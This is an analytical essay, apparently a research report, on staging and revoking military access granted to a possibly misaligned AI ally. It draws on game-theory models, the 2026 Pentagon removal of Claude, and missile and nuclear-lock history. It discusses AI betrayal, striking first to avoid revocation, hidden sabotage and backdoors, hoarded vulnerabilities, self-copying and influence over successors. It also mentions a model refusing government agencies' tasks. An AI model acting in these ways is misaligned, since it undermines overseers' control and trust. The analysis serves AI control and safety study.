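Suppose *b* is 10 and *d* is 0.9. If the arrangement is certain to continue, the ally will forgo any gain up to 100. If there is a one-in-five chance each month that the war ends and the faction withdraws the grant, the limit drops to 10/0.28, or about 36.

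| Chance that the arrangement survives each month | Largest gain the ally will forgo |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
| 95% | 69 |
| 80% | 36 |
| 50% | 18 |
| 0% | 10 |

A grant that would let the ally gain 60 by betrayal is safe in the middle of a long war but unsafe once peace talks progress, even if the ally's aims never change. The faction should therefore shrink its grants as peace approaches, when its commanders are most used to them.

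Shrinking a grant removes the temptation to betray only if it cuts *G* more than it cuts *b*. In Hua and Watson's model the two rise and fall together, so a worker who would betray the manager on a large project would also do so on a small one, and the small project only limits the loss. With an AI ally, a grant can affect one more than the other. Computing time for a project the ally cares about mostly raises *b*, while administrator rights over the missile network mostly raise *G*. It makes sense for the faction to grant computing time more freely than administrator rights, although it has to guess both *G* and *b*.

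### How fast the stages can rise

The economist Joel Watson has studied gradual cooperation since the 1990s. An outline of his research gives the example of arms reductions, which countries usually agree to in phases because a single huge agreement would be disastrous for a side that kept its word while the other cheated. Small stakes can also induce an untrustworthy partner to cheat early, when cheating does little harm. *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other and choose the stakes together. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that trustworthy partners can cooperate by starting small, however pessimistic they are at first.

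The stakes have to rise slowly, though. An ally that means to betray the faction at some point will wait if next month's grant is going to be much larger. If the grant grows from a fraction *a* of its full size to *a′*, Hua and Watson's model implies that such an ally is indifferent between acting now and waiting a month when

*a′*/*a* = (*G* − *b*)/(*dG*),

where *G* and *b* are the values at full size. With *b* at 10, *d* at 0.9 and *G* at 200, the ratio is about 1.056. If the grant grows by more than 5.6 per cent a month, this ally waits. A faction that began at 5 per cent of the full grant and kept to that limit would need about four and a half years to reach the top. Patience makes matters worse. For an ally with *d* at 0.99 and *G* at 2,000, the limit is about half a per cent a month, and the same climb would take 50 years.

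These figures leave out the chance that the war ends first, which would make a hostile ally less willing to wait. But they suggest that a three- or four-month schedule mainly tests whether the ally is impatient.

A slow schedule is also hard to keep to. Suppose the first stage were designed so that every untrustworthy ally would betray the faction in it. An ally that cooperated would then have proved itself, and the faction would want to skip straight to the full grant. But an ally that expected the skip would cooperate in the first stage whatever its aims. Hua and Watson, who model a manager dealing with workers, therefore look for schedules that the manager would not want to change halfway through. They find that in these schedules the stakes rise gradually, and the workers with the most to gain from betrayal drop out first. A general who needs 2,000 drones this week will want to skip stages,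 and the ally can probably predict that.

Hua and Watson also cite laboratory experiments in which people who could choose the stakes started small and built up trust, even when they knew very little about each other. In their own model, a betrayal is always visible and ends the relationship, but an AI ally's betrayal may not be visible. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical misaligned system that mostly does what its developers ask and subtly sabotages only work that is hard to check, so its record would look good at every stage.

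### The last stage and the first strike

If both sides know which month will be the last, the ally has no later benefit to protect in that month and will turn on the faction if doing so gains it more than 10. The faction can foresee this and withdraw the grant a month early, but then the previous month becomes the last and the same reasoning applies. In theory, this repeats until the two sides don't cooperate even in the first month. Salib and Goldstein (2026) acknowledge in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that cooperation in their own model depends on there being no fixed number of rounds. A war has no fixed length either, which helps, but publishing an expiry date for the grant creates a known last round.

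Full control is also a last stage, because once the ally directs all 2,000 drones, it has no larger grant to wait for. When the faction decides whether to grant full control, its riskiest decision, it therefore has a long record of good conduct that a patient hostile ally would also have.

A believable threat of withdrawal causes a different problem, because it gives the ally a reason to act before the faction does. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model in which two sides divide a pot of resources and a war would destroy some of it. In his example, a war destroys 20 per cent of the pot and one side has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 per cent of the pot to that side.

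Suppose that side is an AI ally at the height of its access, and that withdrawing the access would cut its chance of winning to 10 per cent. The faction could then expect 72 per cent from a fight (0.9 × 0.8), so it would never concede more than 28 per cent to avoid one. The ally can work this out in advance, so whatever the faction promises, it would do better to take 40 per cent now than to give up its access peacefully and get at most 28 per cent later.

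Withdrawing a grant in smaller steps leaves room for a deal. If the first step only lowered the ally's chance from 50 to 45 per cent, the faction would still concede up to 56 per cent afterwards rather than fight. Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining when power shifts continuously, and that sudden shifts are more dangerous. However, a gradual withdrawal gives the ally weeks of warning, which a short revocation delay is supposed to prevent. The ally may also see where the steps lead and act before the second one. It is safer never to let a grant raise the ally's chances that far.

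Goldstein also points out that bargaining over an off-switch is bargaining over power, since an AI that accepts the switch becomes weaker. He thinks compromise on such things is unusually difficult. A faction should therefore fit the landing receivers and manual breakers before the first stage, when its AI ally has the least to fight with, rather than try to add them as a condition of the fourth stage.

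### Giving the ally something to lose

Salib and Goldstein think durable grants are safer than revocable ones. An AI that its owners can shut down at will already expects the worst, so further threats barely deter it. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

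Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise never to delete the AI would not reliably solve this. Humans would lose roughly what the AI gains from the promise, so the AI will doubt that they mean to keep their word, especially if they expect the AI to grow stronger. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, because trade leaves both sides better off and gives both a reason to continue. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, an AI earns more from 1,667 exchanges than the 5,000 it could have had by attacking.

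That sum ignores discounting and the risk that the trade stops. The earlier formula, now applied per exchange, includes both and puts the value of continuing at 3/(1 − *ds*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *ds* is above 0.9994. For a perfectly patient AI that makes one exchange a day, the chance of the arrangement ending would have to stay below about 20 per cent a year. Salib and Goldstein's payoffs are only illustrative, but under them a wartime grant with a one-in-five chance of ending each month gives the AI almost no reason to hold back.

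One objection to durable grants is that they also strengthen a hostile ally. Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights would increase the danger if an AI were already moderately powerful, could use its rights to gain more power, and became so strong that it had nothing to fear from a fight and no need to trade. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. They still expect rights to reduce the risk in most cases where rights matter, because they believe conflict with a moderately powerful AI is practically assured if it has no rights.

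A faction at war, by contrast, is deciding whether to arm a system that may not yet be able to threaten it, and granting weapons or network access makes the system more powerful immediately. Salib and Goldstein also say that granting rights too early would do little harm, since people would probably override those rights after a frightening incident. But an AI that believed this would have less reason to rely on its rights.

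Proposals to pay misaligned AIs for their help are a better fit, because they reward the AI without giving it power. Redwood Research's proposal is meant for early systems with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Developers would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI might stop sabotaging research, report security holes or demonstrate its own misalignment. The foundation could spend part of the money once the developers had partly verified the AI's conduct. Most of it would stay invested in escrow until better tools made it possible to judge what the AI had done. This would give the AI a stake in a future that humans control, and so a reason to keep the bargain even where nobody can check.

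*Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* works out when such an offer is enough. Let *C* be the value to the AI of the compensation, *T* the value to it of a takeover by AIs, *p* the chance that humans win, and *q* the amount by which its own defection would raise the chance that they lose. The AI cooperates if

*C* × *p* > (*T* − *C*) × *q*.

Suppose *T* is 100, *C* is 10 and *p* is 0.8. The AI then cooperates as long as defecting would raise the chance of a human defeat by less than about 9 percentage points. Each new stage of access is likely to raise *q*, so compensation that kept the AI loyal with 50 drones may not do so with 2,000. If *p* falls to 0.4 because the side making the promise may not survive to keep it, the limit falls to about 4 points. If the AI is easily satisfied, so that the compensation is worth 50 to it, the limit at the original *p* rises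 to 80 points. The limit therefore depends heavily on whether the AI wants a modest amount of something or as much as it can get, which the faction does not know.

The same proposal warns against giving an AI free control of resources that it could use in a takeover. A faction could follow that advice by making the payment durable and keeping the access revocable. Outsiders would have to hold the payment, for the same reasons that apply to preservation escrow, while access to the drones and passwords would be short-term and conditional. The ally would then have more to lose by striking first, though it would still have a motive to do so.

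### Missiles for Syria and Afghanistan

Governments have long armed fighters whose aims they could not verify, and two American missile programmes show how much the terms of supply matter.

From 2014 the CIA and its partners supplied selected Syrian rebel groups with TOWs, American anti-tank missiles that came largely from Saudi stocks. American officers vetted the groups first. The first known batch, a few dozen missiles at most, went to a single group called Harakat Hazm. Rebels received small numbers at a time, and to get more they had to film each launch and usually return the empty tube. Nobody has published the total supplied, but by 2016 analysts who collected the videos had counted more than a thousand launches.

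Jabhat al-Nusra, then al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, overran Harakat Hazm's main base in early 2015 and displayed TOW missiles it had captured there. Known losses were still small compared with the number of missiles fired, mainly because no group had many in storage. When Washington ended the programme in 2017, it had little to recover, and no buy-back is publicly known.

In 1986 the CIA began supplying Afghan fighters with the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, on much looser terms. It passed the missiles to Pakistan's intelligence service, which chose the recipients. The journalist Steve Coll's book *Ghost Wars* puts the number supplied at 2,000 to 2,500. After the Soviet army left, the CIA tried to buy back what remained, typically for $80,000 to $150,000 a missile. About 600 were still missing in 1996, and Coll reports an estimate that Iran had obtained around a hundred. The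 rest had been fired, destroyed or bought back, but the CIA has not published how many it recovered.

The buy-back had to compete with other buyers, and offering a commander $100,000 also showed him what his missile was worth. The Syrian rules avoided these problems by limiting how much each group held at any time. A faction could copy them by giving its AI ally passwords that work for only one operation, and issuing new ones only after people have checked the record of that operation.

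However, proof of use works poorly for digital access. An empty tube shows that a missile is gone, but a record of how the ally used a password can't show that it left no hidden way back in. The rebels also needed the next delivery because they could not make TOWs themselves. An ally that had copied its own weights to another data centre would need the faction much less.

### Project Glasswing

AI companies already stage access to their strongest models, though they do so to control human users. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a general release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to large organisations including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They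 were to use the model for defence, finding and repairing flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said it wanted to develop better safeguards before making models of this kind widely available.

As with OpenAI's service for the Pentagon, the users do not receive the weights. Closing an account ends their access, but they still know about any unrepaired flaw they found in someone else's software.

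Glasswing is an easy case for staged access. A company like Microsoft earns a great deal from continued access and would gain little by misusing it, so it is well within the limit set by *b*/(1 − *ds*). It also has a reputation to lose and assets that a court can seize. Good conduct by such users is therefore weak evidence about how an AI ally would behave.

Anthropic's order of release is more useful to a faction, because it gave defenders time to repair their systems before others could attack them with similar tools. A faction could likewise use the first stage to have its AI ally search for weaknesses in the networks the ally would gain access to later. The faction's own engineers would have to search too, since an ally that was planning ahead might report most of the weaknesses but hide one to use later.

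## What happened when the Pentagon withdrew an AI model in wartime?

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic's model Claude from its systems during the war with Iran. The removal took about seven months and missed its deadline, even though Claude did nothing to hinder it and Anthropic had offered to help. Most of the delay seems to have occurred because the military wanted a working replacement before it stopped using Claude.

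### Two limits in a contract

The fullest public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

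Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses intelligence and helps commanders find and rank targets. The Jerusalem Post reports that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's tools. This could complicate withdrawal, because instructions written for one model may not work as well with another.

Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did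 not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

In mid-February 2026 a senior official complained that it was unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate over individual uses or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the same official said that a break would require "an orderly replacement". So the administration knew before it acted that it could not just switch Claude off and continue as before.

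On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Excluding Anthropic made sense only if Claude was dangerous, and forcing it to supply Claude made sense only if the military badly needed the model. Anthropic refused on February 26.

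### The orders of February 27

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He also told the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

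On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, by September 1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the date as March 6 and adds that the order called for removal "as soon as practical".

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic objected in court that the Pentagon was making it supply Claude for months while forbidding other contractors to use it. A customer changing suppliers has good reason to insist on a transition period like this, but the same terms would give an AI ally six months' notice while it still had access to the targeting system.

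### Hours for some agencies, months for the military

Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within hours or days. The early times below come from the California court record. The 90 per cent figure comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as reported in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The final date is the date of BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

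| Agency | What happened | Days after February 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 0 |
| General Services Administration | Suspended Anthropic's models on a platform shared by agencies | 0 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access | 4 |
| Treasury | Made the models unavailable on its systems | About 7 |
| Pentagon | Had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work, by its own account | 195 |
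| Pentagon | Had stopped using Claude, according to the BBC | 220 |

The difference probably has a practical cause rather than a technical one. An office that loses Claude can work more slowly for a few weeks, but the military was using it in a war. *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, by McNamee, cites a Washington Post report that Claude, used through Maven, remained a key part of the campaign in Iran. Two sources told the Post that the military would keep using it until a replacement was ready.

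In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the missed deadline to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Suppose Maven had 300 workflows and a team needed one day to test each of them with a new model. One team would need ten months, and ten teams would need one. If the teams had tested a second model before the dispute began, the military could have switched in an afternoon. (The figures are invented.)

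Litigation probably explains little of the delay. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the February orders and the first designation, but she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that second designation, which still prevented contractors from using Claude on defence work, according to MeriTalk.

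The 220 days therefore measure how long the Pentagon took to replace Claude. It could presumably have stopped using the model much sooner if it had accepted a gap in Maven. This distinction doesn't help the faction much, because an AI ally keeps its access for as long as commanders refuse to work without it. At the rates Forethought expects, the ally would have time for between 18 and 220 years of thought in 220 days.

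Work done with the model also remained after it was removed. Trade associations told the California court that contractors had no clear guidance on products containing work done with the help of Anthropic's models, and that some companies would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

### Had Maven already moved?

On September 10 Michael told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. But the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said Claude was still in active use for data analysis the week before the BBC's October 5 report (relayed in hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту*, 2026).

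Both accounts could be true if the late use took place in the last 10 per cent of systems, outside Maven, but BBC News Mundo identifies Maven as the system through which the Pentagon used Claude to analyse intelligence. Alternatively, Maven's main functions may have moved off Claude while some users could still choose it. Michael wrote the memo that justified the removal, so he had a reason to describe it as quick and complete. The BBC's sources may have seen only a few systems. The public evidence doesn't settle the question.

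Different parts of the military also moved at different speeds. A Marine Corps colonel said on March 20 that his service would not use Claude in Maven, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (2026). In April, news reports in the California record indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

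A faction could face the same uncertainty about its AI ally. If it overlooked a copy of a hostile ally, the withdrawal would have failed, which is worse than the breach of a procurement rule caused by an overlooked copy of Claude. Before making the grant, the faction should therefore list every system that will contain the ally and have inspectors from outside the responsible department check the list afterwards.

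### The switch that Anthropic did not have

In the March 2 memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also feared hidden backdoors, and "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

Judge Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do this to a deployed model. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, once Anthropic handed the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users asked it. The deployed model's weights also stayed the same. To change it, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies would test before anyone used it.

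Claude Gov included a monitor that scored users' requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene. The bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were therefore only contractual. If an officer had broken them, Anthropic could not have stopped him by technical means and might never have found out.

By August the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery. This is a more serious worry, since tests before delivery might not reveal the change. But the government also conceded that Claude was itself no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon's replacements were also black boxes.

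If Anthropic is seen as the lender, it had made a grant it could not revoke. OpenAI's cloud-only agreement leaves OpenAI with more control, which gives the Pentagon more reason to fear that OpenAI could shut off the model.

A faction that runs a static model on its own machines is similarly safe from remote interference by the model's maker, but not from the model itself. An AI system with fixed weights can still act on other computers if it has tools and passwords, and any hostile aim already in the weights stays there.

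### Two courts and two laws

The law before Judge Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. On August 27 she ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description and that the designation was arbitrary. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

Judge Lin reasoned in part that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to serve. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". Officials later discussed how to use Mythos. Lin still affirmed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it wanted.

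The D.C. Circuit appeals court considered the second designation under a broader 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On September 25, two of the three judges upheld the designation. The law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that this required no bad motive.

The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Judge Lin's ruling describes one such case from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The case is weak evidence about the military version, but it shows that a static model can refuse an order without anyone intervening.

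The judges also cited a dispute over a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had spoken to a contractor about Claude's role in the operation, and Michael said this created doubt about whether the company would disable its software. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the February orders that the company had no objection.

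The majority responded to the lack of a kill switch by arguing that Anthropic shapes every new version of Claude and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, was concerned that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

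Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion and deceit, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

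The two courts interpreted different laws, and their technical points are compatible. Anthropic could not access a model it had delivered, but the Pentagon would soon want a newer one, and Anthropic would decide how that model behaved. A faction has the same difficulty with its AI ally. If it freezes the ally's weights, the ally gradually falls behind enemy systems, but if it allows regular retraining, it has to make sure that the ally does not influence its successor's goals.

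On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties backed a rehearing. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority used dictionary definitions of key terms when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

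The court had not decided on the request by November 20, and the second designation stands until it does. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### More than one supplier

Michael said in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model. He said it would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because another company might have overtaken that model. His remedy was to use several models. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, though he was defending his own policy.

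Having several suppliers shortens a withdrawal only if the substitutes already work in the same systems. Even with a second company under contract, the Pentagon would still have had to test Maven's workflows. The faction would need to run a second model regularly on real tasks, perhaps one day a week, and write instructions that either model could follow.

A substitute can also have the same problem as the supplier it replaces. If several companies refused to support autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could not get that support by switching among them. If an AI ally had helped to build its own substitute, the substitute could share the ally's hidden aims, so the faction should get one from a separate developer.

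### When the system itself is the adversary

The Pentagon's dispute was with Anthropic, a company with offices, customers and lawyers. Trump could threaten the company with civil and criminal penalties during the transition, and the company could sue. An AI ally might be beyond the reach of any court, and it might not explain its objections in emails and public statements the way Anthropic did.

Nobody has reported that Claude copied itself, altered Maven or misled its users to avoid removal, so the case shows how long withdrawal can take when the AI cooperates. It could take longer if an AI ally resisted. The Pentagon also had three other American suppliers with strong models. If a faction had only one AI system capable of holding off the enemy, its transition period might never end.

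The Pentagon kept using a model that Michael had called part of an "unacceptable national security threat" because commanders wanted it for the war with Iran, even though Iran did not threaten the survival of the United States. A weaker side fighting for its existence would presumably find it harder to do without such a system.

A military might withdraw an AI system faster if it really feared sabotage. Judge Lin concluded that the government had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. If she was right, the seven months show how long an army takes to give up a system it still trusts in practice. A general staff that caught its AI ally planting a backdoor might cut it off the same day, as the civilian agencies did with Claude, and accept the gap in its defences.

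## How much fighting power do revocable terms cost?

The Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude mainly because its commanders would not accept a gap in their targeting system. Revocable terms also reduce a faction's fighting power every day, even if it never withdraws the grant. The loss is small if the AI ally analyses and plans in a rear data centre, but it can be prohibitive if the ally controls weapons while out of contact.

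While in force, revocable terms reduce fighting power in four ways. Decisions take longer, the AI ally stops when it loses its link to the authority that issues permissions, it can't work where the link doesn't reach, and the enemy gains a new target in that authority.

### The four costs

How much a delay matters depends on the task. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, recalls that even in the best conditions his attack-drone team needed about 15 minutes to hit a target after a request. If an officer took one more minute to approve a target picked by the AI ally, the strike would take about 7 per cent longer. But a jet-powered attack drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers more than eight kilometres in that minute, so air defences that wait for approval of each shot may fire too late.

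For some tasks, even a delay of seconds is too long. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the signal between a drone and its pilot can lag by two to three seconds. A truck moving at 80 kilometres an hour travels 44 to 67 metres in that time. Running an AI ally on protected hardware matters much less, since with careful configuration it slows the system by a few per cent.

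A fail-closed system also loses working time whenever it is out of contact for longer than its licence lasts. The loss depends on the length of the licence, which the faction can choose.

Some places have no radio link at all. Jajcay's pilots worked up to 10 kilometres from their targets, and their drones began to lose radio contact as they descended near the ground. A hill or a tall building could block the signal to a target completely. An AI ally that had to stay in contact would have the same gaps in coverage, and no choice of licence removes them for a weapon that is out of contact for the whole war.

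The authority that issues permissions also becomes worth attacking. Suppose the enemy has a 30 per cent chance each month of destroying any one signing office. With three offices, any of which can sign alone, the chance of losing them all in a month falls to about 3 per cent. But if each office also has a 2 per cent chance of coming under the AI ally's influence, having three raises the chance that at least one does from 2 to about 6 per cent. (The figures are invented and treat the offices as independent.)

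A radio off-switch creates another vulnerability. If drones land when they receive a secret code, an enemy who learns the code can land the whole fleet. An expiring licence is safer in this respect because it has no stop command to forge.

### How long should a licence last?

A short licence lets the faction revoke quickly but wastes more working time when the link fails. In a simple model of this trade-off, the authority keeps renewing the licence while the link is up. Let *u* be the average number of hours the link stays up, *m* the average length of an outage in hours, and *T* the number of hours the licence lasts after the last contact.

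Assume that outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, which means that an outage that has already lasted all day is no closer to ending than one that has just begun. The chance that an outage outlasts the licence is then exp(−*T*/*m*). When one does, the AI ally sits idle for another *m* hours on average. Each outage therefore costs *m* · exp(−*T*/*m*) hours of work. One outage occurs in every *u* + *m* hours, so the share of time lost is

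*m* · exp(−*T*/*m*) / (*u* + *m*).

The longest revocation delay is *T*. Suppose the link stays up for an average of 20 hours between outages, and outages last 4 hours on average. The last column below gives the AI ally's thinking time at Forethought's rates.

| Licence length | Time lost to ordinary outages | Hours lost in a five-day outage | Thinking time before the licence expires |
|---|---|---|---|
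| 1 hour | 13% | 119 | 30 hours to 15 days |
| 12 hours | 0.8% | 108 | 15 days to 6 months |
| 24 hours | 0.04% | 96 | 1 month to 1 year |
| 120 hours | Almost none | 0 | 5 months to 5 years |

On this link, every additional nine hours or so on the licence cuts the AI ally's lost working time by a factor of ten. Extending the licence from 1 hour to 12 gives the faction back an eighth of its ally's working time. Extending it from 12 hours to 24 gives back less than 1 per cent but doubles the time a hostile ally has to act. Google's half-hour limit for Gemini would waste nearly 15 per cent of working time on the same link.

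A faction with a less reliable link needs much longer licences. To lose only 1 per cent of working time when outages average 4 hours, it needs a licence of about 11 hours. If outages average 12 hours, it needs about 43 hours. Tripling the average outage almost quadruples the licence length because the link is also down for a larger share of the time.

The model's main weakness is that it treats outages as accidents. If outages average 4 hours, the chance that any one of them lasts five days is about one in ten trillion, but an enemy can cause a five-day outage deliberately by cutting the cables, jamming the radio and bombing the signing office. This would defeat all three shorter licences, since even the 24-hour one would leave the AI ally idle for four of the five days. A licence long enough to outlast the attack would give a hostile ally five days to use its powers after the faction had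 decided to withdraw them.

An enemy can also choose when the outage comes. The 12-hour licence wastes about six hours a month, which would hardly matter if they were scattered at random. But if the enemy can make them coincide with its assault, the faction loses its AI ally when it most needs the help.

Couriers can partly solve this, because a chip with an offline licence can take its permission from a disk. If a motorcyclist can reach every site within ten hours while all the networks are down, 12-hour licences can be renewed throughout a blackout of any length. But the faction has to assign riders to this work, and the enemy can ambush them. Riders also can't reach a drone in flight, a submarine or a surrounded garrison, where commanders often most want a system that can act by itself.

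The faction could also let the licence lapse in steps. After 12 hours without contact, the AI ally might lose permission to choose targets for attack but keep directing air defences until the fifth day. The faction would then lose less fighting power in a blackout, but the permissions that last longest must be ones that a hostile ally could do little harm with. Air defence is a doubtful choice because its missiles can also shoot down the faction's own aircraft.

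### The locks on American nuclear weapons

The fullest record of this conflict comes from American nuclear weapons. Officials wanted weapons that would always work when the President ordered their use and never work otherwise. But any device that helps prevent unauthorized or accidental use can break, or its code can be unavailable, when the weapon is needed, which makes the weapon less reliable.

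The United States first tried to keep control of its nuclear weapons by giving legal custody of them to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The journalist Eric Schlosser writes in *Command and Control* that by 1950 civilian custody had in many respects become a legal fiction. At one storage site in Killeen, Texas, the commission had 11 employees and the military had 500, including all 200 guards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, still called civilian custody a grave threat to readiness. They wanted the weapons on military bases and an end to slow procedures for authorising their use. They got much of this during the 1950s.

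By 1960 American nuclear weapons were also with allied forces in Europe, sometimes on another country's aircraft and guarded by a single American sentry. Members of a congressional committee visited the bases and were alarmed. President Kennedy read their report, stopped sending more weapons to the allies, and ordered studies of how to control those already there. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, began an urgent programme to build coded locks. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a presidential memorandum of June 1962 on fitting the locks to weapons in NATO, and another of March 1963 giving the project the highest national priority.

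A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. It was first called a "prescribed action link", but officials chose a less restrictive word, hoping to appease the military. The Joint Chiefs had objected that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and considered readiness more important.

Washington first put locks on weapons that foreign soldiers might seize, and was slower to lock those held by its own crews. The same could happen with an AI ally. Commanders would probably accept strict limits at first, when the ally is a stranger, but begin to resent those limits after fighting beside it for a year.

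For years, the lock on the Minuteman, an American land-based missile, probably restrained nobody. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, asked Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, about the locks. McNamara answered confidently that he had seen to their installation himself. Blair told him, and the public in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), that the Air Force had set the code to eight zeros and that the crews knew it.

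The Pentagon denies this. After lawmakers asked about the story, the military told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing the crews' 1973 technical manual, which instructed them to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". This leaves a little room for the denial, since the zeros could in principle have been a resting position, but Blair found no step in the launch checklist for entering any other code. He also quotes an official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, describing a 1977 programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres. If the code was in the launch centres until then, the crews already had access to it, whatever its digits were.

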